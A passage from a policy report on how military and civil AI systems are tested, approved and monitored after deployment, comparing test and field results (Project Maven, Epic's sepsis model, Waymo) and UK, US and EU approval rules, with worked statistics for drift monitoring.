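These figures compare operational test results with requirements, not with combat results, but they show how much worse a system can perform in realistic use than in its developer's trials. The National Academies point out, however, that developmental tests can be harsher than real use, for instance when engineers deliberately wear out a part.

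The review also reports that major systems met their reliability requirements in 41 percent of operational tests between 1985 and 1990, but in 20 percent between 1996 and 2000. In the mid-1990s, the Pentagon had abolished many standards and cut the staff who oversaw testing. Other things changed in those years too, so the decline may have had other causes. The precedent is still worrying because the Pentagon has cut its operational test office again.

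Weapons sometimes perform in war as they did in tests. In June 2025 the Air Force dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* describes the test office's report that the bombs guided accurately to their aimpoints and "functioned as intended", and its decision to take the bomb off its oversight list. Fourteen successes in 14 trials are only enough to show reliability of at least 81 percent at 95 percent confidence, though the office also had years of test data. A bomb can also hit its aimpoint without destroying what lies underneath, so intelligence agencies had to assess the damage separately.

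### Hospitals and clinics

Medicine has better field data than defence, because hospitals usually find out what was wrong with the patient. One well-known failure involved a program from the software company Epic that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Epic had reported an AUROC (the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without) of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the program missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, and 12 percent of those it flagged had it.

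Part of this gap may come from what each side counted. A program that sees a doctor order antibiotics can "predict" sepsis that the doctor already suspects. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model did little better than chance when only scores from before clinicians began to act were counted. Testers should therefore check that the two figures measure the same thing before looking for other causes of a gap. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

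In a 2019 study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease in Thailand found 97 percent of the cases that needed referral in stored photographs, while human graders found 74 percent. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of nurses using the program in 11 clinics. There, the program rejected 21 percent of 1,838 pictures as too poor to grade, partly because nurses took them in rooms they couldn't darken. If every patient with a rejected picture had gone without an examination, the share of cases found would have fallen from 97 percent to about 77 percent.

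Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published a larger trial in 2022, with 7,651 patients at nine sites. The program found 91 percent of cases that threatened sight, and the retina specialists who graded the same pictures found 85 percent. The definition of a case was stricter than in 2019, so the 91 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier 97 percent, but the program kept its advantage over human graders when it was used in ordinary clinics.

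Recalls are a broader but cruder measure of field performance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that 60 of 950 AI devices authorised in the United States had 182 recalls between them. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before sale missed faults that users soon met. The measure is crude because a recall can concern a cable or a label rather than the AI, and a device that nobody monitors may never be recalled.

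### Robotaxis

Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so on the most important measure the field record supports the company's tests. But its recalls show that a good average can hide specific weaknesses. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers at low speed. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such cases since the start of the school year, at least five of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Recalls like these are normally software updates too, so the cars stay on the road.

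Cruise, a former competitor, fared much worse. In October 2023 a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its designers had made pulling over the fallback without foreseeing that someone might be underneath the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company recalled 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later.

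### The measured gaps side by side

| System | Test or earlier figure | Later figure | Sample for the later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, from Afghanistan to the Philippines | 70% success | 30% | Not published | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Project Maven, from all conditions to bad weather | About 60% accuracy | Below 30% | Not published | Air Force Times |
| Air Force target recognition with a new sensor | 90% by its own estimate | About 25% | Not published | *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* |
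| Epic's sepsis program | AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 | 38,455 hospital stays | Wong and colleagues |
| Eye screening in Thailand | 97% of cases found | 91%, with a stricter definition | 7,651 patients | Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues |

None of the three military rows has a published sample, and none strictly compares a formal test with combat. Project Maven's 70 percent was itself a field result, and both Air Force figures come from an experiment.

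### Which results become public

Secrecy keeps much of the evidence from the public. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and has a classified budget, and wonders whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view. Even unclassified results are becoming harder to find. According to POGO, a group that monitors the American government, the Pentagon's operational test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports on 30 July 2026. The Pentagon cited operational security. The office had already cut the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Congress's audit office warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

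Often nobody knows what happened in the field. When a detector misses a lorry, it leaves no record of the miss, and someone may have to inspect the site to learn what a missile hit. Shortly before the Iran war, Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one, according to press reports cited by Air Force Times. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that forces that don't assess the effects of operations involving AI can't tell whether their tools make things better or worse. Assessing results can also have consequences for the people who do it. A source told CNN that the defence secretary and the White House were upset when a military intelligence agency's analysis of the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites undercut the president's account, and the agency's director later lost his job, according to Egypt Independent.

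Publicity has the opposite effect, making field results look worse than they are, because failures get more coverage than successes. The destruction of a school is reported around the world, but a correctly identified missile launcher gets little attention among 13,000 targets. Journalists report on robotaxis that illegally pass school buses but seldom on the human drivers who do the same every day.

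Checking a random sample of strikes gives a better estimate of the error rate than relying on the errors that reporters prove. Suppose 40 of 1,000 strikes, or 4 percent, hit the wrong thing, and reporters investigate 10 strikes and prove 8 of them wrong. An official who divides the 8 known errors by all 1,000 strikes gets an error rate of 0.8 percent, and a critic who divides them by the 10 investigated strikes gets 80 percent. If the army instead checked 100 strikes chosen at random, it would probably find about four errors, which gives a 95 percent interval from 1 to 10 percent. That range is wide, but it contains the true rate.

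## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

An army has to decide whether to deploy the detector before it has any results from the field, and the tests may have made the system look better than it is. The official who decides will probably get separate reports on tests with stored pictures, missions with crews, and attacks, and there is no formula for combining them into a decision.

### The assurance case

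An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It divides one broad claim into smaller, checkable claims. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence, organises all the evidence about a system, from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity test reports, around such claims.

For the detector, the broad claim might be that it is acceptable for reporting convoys to an analyst in the border region, in daylight, from April to October. Every part of that wording limits the claim. Evidence that the detector helps an analyst is not evidence that artillery can fire on its list. The smaller claims could look like this, with invented results:

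| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds at least 85 in 100 vehicle tiles in villages | Testers used tiles the developers had never seen | 268 of 300 tiles found | The tiles come from only 30 flights |
| At most 3 in 1,000 empty tiles cause an alert | Testers used the same cut-off as for sensitivity | 40 alerts on 20,000 empty tiles | The border region has greenhouses and the test area had none |
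| A mislabelled ambulance rarely leads to a strike | The detector seldom errs, and a position check catches most errors | No errors on 1,500 ambulances; the check stopped 290 of 300 planted errors | A new type of ambulance may be missing from both the training pictures and the position list |
| Crews stop relying on it outside its domain | A monitor warns them and they react | Crews noticed 57 of 60 warnings in a field trial | The crews were expecting warnings |
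| The army will field the version that passed | The two files are identical | Matching digital fingerprints | Engineers compressed the model after the test |

The last column is the most useful for the person deciding. In the first row, if the 300 tiles are independent, finding 268 puts the lower limit on sensitivity at about 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence, which supports the claim. But if the tiles come from 30 flights, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.2 within each flight, they are equivalent to about 107 independent tiles. The limit then drops to about 83 percent, which does not support the claim, even though the test was done correctly. The same score on two tiles from each of 150 flights would support it.

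Doubt about ambulances is harder to remove, because nobody can list every type of ambulance that might appear. The team can test some unfamiliar types, but after that an official has to accept or refuse the remaining risk.

Critics object that an assurance case depends too much on its reader's judgement. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports discussions with people who might have to use such cases for certification, accepts that different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict but that objective criteria are hard to write. Auditors also need to know both safety engineering and data science. A checklist would give more consistent verdicts, but the first row would probably have passed one with the item "at least 300 independent test tiles". An assurance case at least requires someone to write down why 300 tiles are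 enough.

Preparing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

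### Who should assess it

An independent adviser approved the Nimrod safety case without checking it properly, so independence isn't enough. But it removes one strong motive to overlook doubts. A programme manager who has promised a detector by spring, for example, has a motive to accept 30 flights as enough evidence.

Independence also has drawbacks. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) suggests that assurance may be most valuable early on when resources are short, and two of the experts who commented on its framework wanted a continuing partnership between assessor and developer. Involving an assessor early makes sense because they can ask for 150 flights before anyone has flown 30. But an assessor who has advised a team for a year then judges the results of their own advice. To avoid this, an army could use one assessor during development and another for the final decision.

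Assessors also need access, but suppliers may want to hide the details of their part of the case to protect trade secrets. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) points out that models built for secret work will probably never be released to the public, so researchers outside government won't be able to examine their security. Qualified people are also scarce. In *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) found that several factors limit both supply and demand for assurance services in Britain.

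### The British gate

In British defence, the level of risk determines who approves a use of AI. Under paragraph 88 of JSP 936, every use gets an overall rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The Ministry of Defence calls this an ethical risk rating, but it also covers physical harm.

| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a top civil servant, or ministers by exception |
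| Major | A body for the whole department, such as its investment committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate |

This lets senior officials spend their time on the most serious risks. But the rating uses residual risk, which assumes that all the controls are in place and "working as intended". Controls can work less well than assumed. The estimated rate of strikes on ambulances, for example, rose sevenfold once testers measured how often analysts catch the detector's errors. A team that rates its project at the outset has no such measurement, so it could underrate a severe risk and send it to an official who should only see moderate ones. Approvers would do well to ask for a second rating that assumes the most important control fails.

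Paragraph 206 covers "assurance risk", which arises when imprecise requirements or unpredictable behaviour make a system hard to assess. If this risk is too high, teams must not adopt AI. A lack of good evidence can therefore be a reason to refuse a system, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, reviews the requirements of the JSP 936 directive and identifies eight areas of difficulty in applying it, including how to judge whether evidence and argument are adequate. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, another is human-AI interaction, and the paper concludes that the directive is a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. Because Cockburn and Farrow studied the directive's text rather than a sample of projects, they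 could identify where teams are likely to struggle but could not measure how often they do.

The UK Ministry of Defence has filled some of the gaps. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a ministry publication, reports that each of its main organisations now has a senior officer for responsible AI. The Defence AI Centre published a handbook in 2026, which the law firm Burges Salmon regards as an important sign of how the ministry expects suppliers to provide evidence.

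### The American gate

The United States requires a special review by senior officials only for autonomous weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, three officials must review these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the head of acquisition for the second.

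The first review covers the design and the test plans, when changes are still cheap. At the second, the officials must verify the test results and that the programme will monitor the weapon in service and can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Any of the three officials can stop the weapon. But one of them is in charge of buying weapons, while the independent test director has only a representative on the working group that supports the officials.

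The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups from this review, though not from ordinary testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against such objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it

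The first exemption is the widest. An armed drone carrying the detector needs no senior review if it attacks only the lorries an operator selects. It does need review if it can attack any lorry of a certain model, because the directive does not count a type of vehicle as a selected target. However, an operator who accepts every suggestion within two seconds has still formally selected the target, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that operators will do this.

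The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) criticised the 2012 version for leaving a similar phrase undefined, which invited broad interpretation, and the 2023 version doesn't define it either. The waiver paragraph also doesn't set an expiry date. The legal review and testing duties still apply under a waiver, but three senior people no longer have to read the results and agree that they are good enough.

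The directive is stricter about prototypes. It defines fielding as any operational use, regardless of how the weapon was bought, so a programme can't avoid the review by calling a weapon used in combat a prototype.

### The European gate

The EU AI Act requires a provider to complete a conformity assessment, which checks a high-risk system against the Act's requirements, before selling the system or putting it into service. For most of the uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself by examining its own quality management and technical documentation. An outside organisation, called a notified body, assesses some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

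Harmonised standards are meant to make self-assessment less arbitrary. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A draft standard does not create this presumption. The lateness of the standards was a main reason why the amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the duties, from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The standard on attacks against AI is not due until January 2027. If it appears on time, providers of AI for the listed uses will have about 11 months to apply it before their duties begin.

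A provider that passes a test may have met only a threshold it set itself. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 British and EU documents with public services in mind. It found that the documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

The EU also has a waiver, with tighter limits than the American one. A national authority can allow a system into service before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security, but only for a limited period. In an emergency, the police can start using the system first and apply for authorisation afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it and discard the results.

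| | UK defence | US defence | EU civil |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Every use of AI | Autonomous weapons outside four exemptions | High-risk systems |
| Who decides | Depends on the risk rating | Three senior officials, twice | Usually the provider |
| Exception | Teams that can't comply plan a route to compliance | Waiver for urgent military need | Temporary authorisation |
| Main weakness | The rating assumes that controls work | Target lists approved by a hurried operator escape review | Providers judge their own evidence |

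### The American change of course

The Pentagon has been loosening its testing and approval process since 2025. In May of that year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office's staff cut by about half, to some 45 people. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 treats hurdles in testing and evaluation as operational risks, lets a board waive requirements that don't come from statute, and aims to have new models in use within 30 days of their release.

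The board can't waive the testing duties in Title 10, but the parts of a test plan written for AI are among the easiest to waive, because most of what makes a test suitable for AI is in manuals and guidance. The core rules lack much of the AI-specific content. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) found that the department's procedure for buying software covers AI testing explicitly only when a programme adds guidance from the chief AI office.

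Thirty days could be enough for tests done at a desk. Certifying a language model for 40 uses would take one person a year of grading, which twelve people could do in a month. A trial with 20 crews by day and night would take longer, however many people the office hired.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Yearly reviews could help, because the January 2023 directive predates most of today's models, but they could equally be used to weaken the requirements every year.

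Proposals differ on what the update should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, would treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee wanted the directive to cover mission planning as well, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Either of the last two changes could bring the hurried operator's target list under review.

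The committee included its proposal in its version of the annual defence bill, and a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. According to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), both chambers published versions that day. The bill was not yet law. Two sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) directly concern testing. Section 212 covers deputy directors for the operational test office and the availability of its annual reports, and Section 218 covers an alternative test pathway for selected programmes.

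### What delay costs and what haste costs

The argument for faster approval is serious. Enemy drones are killing soldiers now, and a defence that stops half of them is far better than one still in testing. The enemy changes its drones every few months, so a weapon that passes a two-year test may have faced drones the enemy no longer uses. Realistic data come mainly from operations, so delaying a system's deployment also delays the evidence needed to improve it.

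Hegseth's orders on counter-drone weapons rest on this reasoning. A spokesperson for the task force in charge said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A November memo then set out to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The Pentagon's new Autonomous Warfare Command has a similar purpose, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that many armed forces, not only those of the US, are under pressure to buy and deploy AI faster while they try out different ways of assuring it.

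An untested weapon can kill the troops it was meant to protect, and civilians who never agreed to the risk. In a letter to Hegseth about the 90-day revision, Senator Gallego (2026) argued that fielding weapons hastily could also lose the United States the military advantage it was meant to secure. If an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who knew this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

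A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Say a good detector saves four lives a month by warning of attacks, and a bad one costs six until somebody notices and the army withdraws it. There is a one in five chance that the detector is bad. A two-month test would catch nine bad detectors in ten and never reject a good one. The expected number of lives saved over the first year is then:

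| Time before anyone notices a bad detector | Field it now | Test it first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35 | 32 |
| 6 months | 31 | 31 |
| Not within the year | 24 | 31 |

Fielding a system at once is better than waiting only if its errors are discovered quickly. This calculation gives every life equal weight and doesn't account for the fact that the people who die from a bad detector may not be the people a good one protects. Still, it is a reason to ask, for each system, how soon anyone would know that it was failing.

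Operators of a weapon that defends a base against drones usually learn within minutes whether it worked, because a missed drone explodes. When a detector misses a convoy, the error leaves no trace, and a wrong strike on a distant building may take months to investigate. Rapid fielding is therefore easier to justify for counter-drone weapons than for software that recommends targets.

The field record is consistent with this, though nobody has run a proper comparison. Software that guides drones through the last stretch of flight seems to have raised hit rates in Ukraine severalfold, and operators can often see on video whether a drone hit. Holding the software back until it had passed every test in the manual would have been a mistake. Project Maven improved quickly in its first field trial, but false detections remained a problem long afterwards. In Minab, outdated information apparently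 went unnoticed until after the strike on the school. Repairs can be slow even when the fault is known, as with Waymo's unsuccessful update for stopped school buses.

An approval can be limited in scope and time. The army could give the detector to two brigades for reporting convoys, forbid artillery to fire on its alerts without a second source, and make the permission expire after three months unless the brigades send back a checked sample of results. The army would get most of the benefit early, but the arrangement depends on commanders obeying the artillery restriction when they are short of time and most want to ignore it.

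### Who may call a model unreliable

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned a judgement that no one had made at any of these gates. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's actions against the company in February and March as unprecedented and coercive. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

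Anthropic argued, in part, that current systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the government disagreed. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, by the British trade body techUK, calls the dispute an assurance failure because the two sides had no shared basis for settling the question and the military had no independent way to evaluate the model.

Anthropic's judgement deserves weight because it has seen the model's training and internal tests, and because suppliers seldom play down their own products. The Pentagon knows the missions, though it can't disclose much about them, and unlike Anthropic it answers to elected officials. It can also fairly object that a supplier with a veto could withdraw a capability during a war. Both have other interests as well, since Anthropic has a reputation to protect and the Pentagon has a deadline to meet.

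How often a model fails is a separate question from how much failure is acceptable. If a model picks the wrong target in 1 of 200 simulated engagements, the government and the supplier can agree on that figure and still disagree about whether to use the model. Testers should measure the rate, ideally ones independent of both sides. The government decides, within the law, what rate is acceptable, though a company can still decline to sell for that purpose. Under Directive 3000.09, whoever wants to field an autonomous weapon has to show that it works. A supplier's warning doesn't prove that it fails, but they have to address the warning in the assurance case. American testers had no standard way to do this, because the department's manual on operational testing of AI leaves out generative models.

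The two court decisions also don't establish how often Claude would choose the wrong target. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

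The June 2026 memorandum may make suppliers less willing to raise such doubts. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. A supplier that fears losing its contracts has a reason to keep quiet about a weakness that only its engineers know about. A contract could reduce that fear by protecting suppliers that report their systems' limits, and by naming in advance the test, the pass mark and an evaluator both sides accept.

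## Monitoring and retesting after deployment

Approval is based on tests of one version of a system under certain conditions, and both can change within weeks. The developers may retrain the detector, the brigade may move to another valley, or the enemy may buy better nets. The principle documents therefore demand testing over a system's "entire life-cycle". The US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI says testing must "extend into operations and sustainment" (US Department of Defense, paragraph 3.2.a).

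This means somebody in the brigade using the detector has to keep its logs, check a sample of its results, report errors to the developers and have the authority to stop using it. These tasks also need a budget. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, contracts too often treat this work as an optional extra.

### Conditions and performance

Paragraph 179 of the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires teams to monitor the environment to check that the system is still within its operational design domain. Paragraph 180 requires them to check that the system still performs acceptably. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, an expert should also check its output.

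Monitoring the operating conditions can't replace monitoring the detector's performance, or vice versa. If the detector finds fewer lorries although the weather and terrain match the approved domain, the enemy may have changed its camouflage. Once snow has fallen, the crew is using the detector outside the conditions for which there is evidence. Even if it still seems to work, a few days of good results don't replace a winter test.

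The people who use a system also change after it is deployed. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of an American toolkit for responsible AI, adds users' errors, misuse and loss of skill to the list of things to monitor. For example, after a year of using the detector, analysts may be worse at searching pictures without it.

### Drift in the inputs

Input monitoring compares the data a system receives now with the data from its tests. It needs no correct answers, so it can give a warning on the first day of snow. One common measure is the population stability index. Testers sort a feature, such as the brightness of each tile, into bands. If *p* is a band's share in the test data and *q* its share now, the index is the sum over all bands of

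(*q* − *p*) × ln(*q* / *p*).

| Brightness of tile | Share in the tests | Share this week | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 20% | 10% | 0.07 |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Bright | 20% | 50% | 0.27 |

The total is about 0.42. Banks use the same index for credit scoring and conventionally treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. An army can't use that convention to work out how many lorries the detector now misses, so testers should set their own limit by measuring sensitivity on pictures with different amounts of drift.

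Statistical significance is a poor basis for the limit. One flight produces 10,000 tiles, and with that many, even a trivial change in brightness will look significant, so ripening wheat could set off the alarm every summer.

Input monitoring also misses changes in what the pictures mean. If the enemy starts moving troops in ordinary delivery vans, the pictures still look exactly like those in the tests and the detector still correctly labels the vans as civilian, but the analysts no longer find the convoys. Only a check against what was in the vans would reveal the problem.

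### Drift in the results

Checking results against the correct answers measures what the army cares about, but a drone unit may never learn those answers. For example, sending a patrol to find out whether a distant lorry carried troops could get people killed.

The cases that a unit can check are rarely typical. If patrols visit only reported convoys near the main road, where the detector works well, the measured error rate will be too low. The unit should choose at random from the reports it can safely check, and record which areas it has to leave out. It also needs to check some places where the detector found nothing.

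An army knows where its own vehicles are, so it can fly the drone over its own convoys every week and compare the detector's output with the position logs. It can then learn within hours whether the detections were correct, although friendly lorries without camouflage nets are easier to find than the enemy's.

### How long it takes to notice

Suppose that 5 percent of a unit's convoy reports were wrong during testing, and the army wants to know if the error rate doubles to 10 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real doubling (statisticians call this chance the power of the test). If *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ the new one, the number of reports to check is approximately

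*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The 1.645 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the power. The answer is about 150 reports. Smaller changes take far longer to detect:

| Error rate rises from 5% to | Reports to check | Time at 5 checks a week | Time at 25 checks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | about 820 | 164 weeks | 33 weeks |
| 10% | about 150 | 30 weeks | 6 weeks |
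| 15% | about 45 | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |

With a sample of 150 checked reports, the unit would raise the alarm at 13 or more errors. If the unit sends 50 reports a week and checks five of them, it will take 30 weeks to check 150. In that time, a doubled error rate will produce about 75 extra wrong reports.

The unit can detect a rise in errors sooner by keeping a running score, a method known as a cumulative sum chart. Each wrong report adds 13 points, each correct one subtracts 1, and the score never falls below zero. At five checks a week, a unit that investigates whenever the score reaches about 50 can expect a false alarm roughly once every four years. It would notice a doubling in the rate of wrong reports after about 20 weeks on average, which is faster than waiting for a full batch but still slow in wartime.

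JSP 936 asks for monitoring at an "appropriate rate" without giving a figure, but an army can use the calculation to set one. An army that will tolerate at most six weeks of doubled errors needs about 25 checks a week. If it can carry out only five, it should know that it is accepting a delay of several months in detecting the change.

### What to do in the meantime

A drift alarm on the inputs is weak evidence that the detector has become worse, but it is enough to justify modest precautions. The operator should take these rather than carry on as normal for 30 weeks while waiting for proof. The unit can require a second source before anyone acts on a report, stop using the detector in the conditions that set off the alarm, and check more reports until it knows the cause.

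Units can also pool their results. Six brigades that each check five reports a week will have checked 150 in five weeks. Pooling works only if the brigades use the same version of the system in similar conditions, because a problem in one brigade's area could disappear in the average. Each brigade should therefore also keep its own running score.

The precautions should depend on the possible harm. If the detector only counts traffic for road repairs, the army can wait for the evidence before acting. If artillery fires at targets the detector lists, the army should suspend that use at the first credible warning and resume it once checks find no problem. Some suspensions will be unnecessary, and the commander has to accept this in advance. Otherwise, the unit will probably start ignoring warnings after two false alarms in a busy month.

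### Triggers for a new test

Some changes justify a new test before any monitor reports a problem. The US Department of Defense requires programme managers to set the criteria that will trigger further operational testing after fielding, and gives new sensors, new data feeds and changing threats as reasons to evaluate a system again. For the detector, the list might look like this:

| Change | What could go wrong | Test before relying on it |
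|---|---|---|
| New model version | It loses old abilities | Old and new test cases, then the independent test dataset |
| New camera or processor | Pictures or calculations differ slightly | The same scenes through old and new equipment |
| New theatre | Unfamiliar ground, vehicles and weather | Local pictures, scored separately for each condition |
| New enemy tactic | The enemy has found a weakness | Attack tests that copy the tactic and vary it |
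| New use of the reports | The same error does more harm | A new risk assessment and a trial with the new users |

Paragraph 176 of the British directive requires teams to show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantive change to the host system, which may include a new processor or operating system (UK Ministry of Defence). A project office might treat either change as routine maintenance and overlook this requirement.

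CSIS proposes that the contract specify what triggers retraining and name the person responsible for each decision. That would help because a brigade, a project office and a supplier can each reasonably assume that one of the others is monitoring the system. But retraining is only one possible response to a problem, and if the cause is a dirty lens, new training images would be expensive and would not help.

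### Testing an update

Paragraph 172 of JSP 936 requires teams to run regression tests after an update and to test the new behaviour. Paragraph 122 requires users to take part in testing after retraining (UK Ministry of Defence), because a higher model score doesn't guarantee that the model and its users perform better together. Suppose analysts have learned that their detector misses lorries in shadow, so they search the shadows themselves. The new version finds those lorries but misses some on bridges. Its score rises, but the analysts keep searching the shadows, so the team may find fewer lorries than before.

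An army can limit the damage from a bad update by introducing it in stages. The new version first runs on recorded flights, then on live flights where nobody sees its output, then on two of twelve drones. At each stage, testers compare it with the old version on the same pictures. Staging takes time, and a unit whose detector no longer works against the enemy's new nets may reasonably want the update on all twelve drones immediately.

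The European Defence Agency noted in 2025, according to CSIS, that defence needs updates faster than a full qualification cycle allows. If requalification takes four months and the enemy changes its nets every three, each version is out of date by the time it is approved. CSIS would give routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same domain, a faster route than new designs or new domains. This distinction is sensible as long as routine updates still get a meaningful, if shorter, test, because retraining on fresh data can make a model lose old abilities.

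### Going back and withdrawing

Testers of American military AI must support ways to "revert to prior versions or safer modes" when a deployed system performs badly, along with automatic alerts and disengagement (US Department of Defense, paragraph 4.3.b). Returning a drone to an earlier version of its model, for example, known as rollback, requires a saved copy that runs on the drone's current software and reads its current map format, and a crew that has practised the switch.

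Rollback works only when the update caused the fault. If the detector is failing because of snow, the previous version will fail too, perhaps more badly. An operator who sees errors rise after an update should therefore run both versions on the same recent pictures before deciding whether to roll back. With a rented language model, the supplier may already have switched off the old version. CSIS proposes minimum notice periods for such changes, and a neutral third party to hold copies of the model and training data.

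When no version is good enough, the army has to withdraw the system, which is realistic only if the unit can do the job another way. JSP 936 says training should cover situations that force users back to older ways of working. Analysts who haven't searched a picture unaided for a year will need the practice. *Principles into Practice*, a British training card, lists decommissioning as a stage of the life cycle, to prevent leftover risks. One such risk is that a map still shows lorries marked by a detector the army withdrew months ago.

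### Civil rules

Civil regulators have made monitoring a legal duty with deadlines. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it, and suspend its use if they think it presents a risk.

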